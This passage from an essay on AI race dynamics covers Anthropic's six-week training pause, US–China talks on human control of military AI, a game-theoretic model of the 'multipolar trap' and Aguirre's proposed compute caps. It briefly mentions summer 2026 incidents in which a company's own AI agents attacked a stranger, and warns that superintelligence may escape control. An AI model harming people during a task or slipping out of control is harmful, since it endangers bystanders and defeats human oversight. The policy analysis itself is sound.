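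Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Companies would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Like others who think alignment isn't enough, Altman and Brockman warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. He has a point about audits, which may cost a start-up nearly as much as a large company. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would mostly slow companies that use their best model to build its successor. A company can also be right about the danger even if it wants protection from competitors. Congress could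 address much of the objection by applying the rules only above a certain amount of computing power.

Anthropic's latest pause differs from the summer ones because no incident caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. Amodei said the delay would last longer if the safeguards weren't ready. But smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and so encourages other companies to do both.

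### Washington and Beijing

American companies often say that they can't slow down much unless China does too. The two governments began talking about this in September, when they held their first AI dialogue, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Two days after that article, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

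In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. The plan was sensible because both measures would spread knowledge of the danger, and that knowledge could remove the trap in the two-laboratory game. Sharing a testing method also reveals less about who is ahead than sharing a test result.

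Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media article, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The leaders therefore discussed AI by the deadline, but it is unclear whether their officials also exchanged testing methods.

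The most specific result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said that both presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds would still count as involved, and no foreign inspector would be present to see how quickly he did it.

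Meanwhile, competition intensified. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the game's terms, he thinks *E* is large. A government that believes this may rush even when it knows the technology could be disastrous.

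Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which reports on a Politico article, says he will probably avoid any big move when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami this month. Few people know what the pact would contain, and he would need both the United States and China to support it.

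### Whether the pauses refute the trap

Two of the leading developers stopped some of their most valuable work, in Anthropic's case without an incident to force it, which counts against the claim that competitors can never hold back. One explanation is that the events of the summer changed what they believed. A company whose own agents attack a stranger may raise its estimate of *L*, and in the game, a higher estimate leads a developer to take more care.

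But in the game, companies still in the trap would also take short pauses. Suppose both laboratories have a 50 per cent chance of winning, the chance of disaster is already 10 per cent, and *L* is only 100. Each then expects 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35. Suppose one of them can lower the chance of disaster to 9 per cent with a pause that lowers its own chance of winning by *x* points. It would then expect 0.91 × (50 − *x*) − 9, which is more than 35 as long as *x* is below about 1.6. A purely selfish laboratory would therefore take a pause that lowered its chance of winning by one point. It would still refuse to stop rushing altogether, because that would lower its chance of winning by 30 points and the chance of disaster by 10, or three points for each point of risk removed.

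The pauses of eleven days, two weeks and six weeks probably set the companies back very little, because they used the time to repair their own systems, which they needed to do before they could safely train anything bigger. The pauses refute the crudest version of the multipolar trap, in which nobody ever slows down for any reason. They don't show that a company would wait while a rival overtook it, and Anthropic said in its February policy that it might not. Better evidence could come in January. If Anthropic finds its safeguards inadequate and still waits after a competitor releases a stronger model, that would count heavily against the trap.

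The appeals for legislation are also some evidence that the trap exists, since people who could comfortably restrain themselves wouldn't need Congress to restrain everyone. The owners of the ten fishing boats might all sincerely vote for a quota in the evening and still go out fishing the next morning.

### Limits enforced through chips

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to impose the restraint. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can govern systems that lack one of the three, such as a brilliant program that only designs proteins or a versatile assistant that acts only under supervision. He would forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, at least until scientists understand how to control them and humanity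 has decided to go ahead. Landry's argument implies that no amount of understanding would be enough to control them, so the ban would have to be permanent.

Aguirre proposes four measures:

- **Accounting.** Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI, and technical methods would let others verify the figures.
- **Hard caps.** The law would limit that computing power, and security features built into AI chips, like those in modern phones, would help to enforce the limit.
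- **Strict liability.** Developers of the most dangerous kind of system would pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, while makers of safer systems would have some protection.
- **Tiered rules.** The more dangerous a system was, the more proof of safety its developer would have to give before building or releasing it.

The first two measures would change the race itself. Suppose caps cut a lone rusher's chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, because it could no longer just use more chips than its rival. Its gain from rushing would then be only 4 − 0.1*L*, so caution would be the better choice whenever *L* was above 40. Two laboratories with *L* at 100, which were in the trap without caps, would both hold back. Liability raises *L*, but only up to a point, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Caps therefore matter more for disasters whose damage would exceed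 what any company could pay.

Aguirre thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Governments could therefore work through those companies, much as they control enriched uranium, without a world government or anything like Bostrom's freedom tags. He is right about this bottleneck, and American export controls already depend on it. But a fixed cap would weaken as software improves. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves each year, the same limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing power after three years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

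China could also get around the bottleneck by making its own advanced chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they may still buy under licence because they are trying to build their own supply, and he thinks they are many years behind. Until they catch up, the United States and the other countries that make the most advanced chips could build caps into nearly all of them. After that, Chinese factories would have to build in the caps too. So far the United States has used its control of chips to stay ahead of China, which gives China a strong reason to replace them and little reason to trust American chips with built-in caps.

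An alternative is to offer incentives, as the Montreal Protocol's members did when they offered reluctant countries money, extra time and continued trade. The United States could similarly sell China capped chips in return for inspections and an equal cap on American data centres. Trump is far from offering that. He has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, and in November he said he would accept selling China no chips at all.

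Aguirre admits that the political will is missing and expects that, if it comes in time, it will come when people realise what AI companies are doing. The incidents of 2026 changed what company leaders say, and some politicians have gone further. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but Congress had passed neither by early December.
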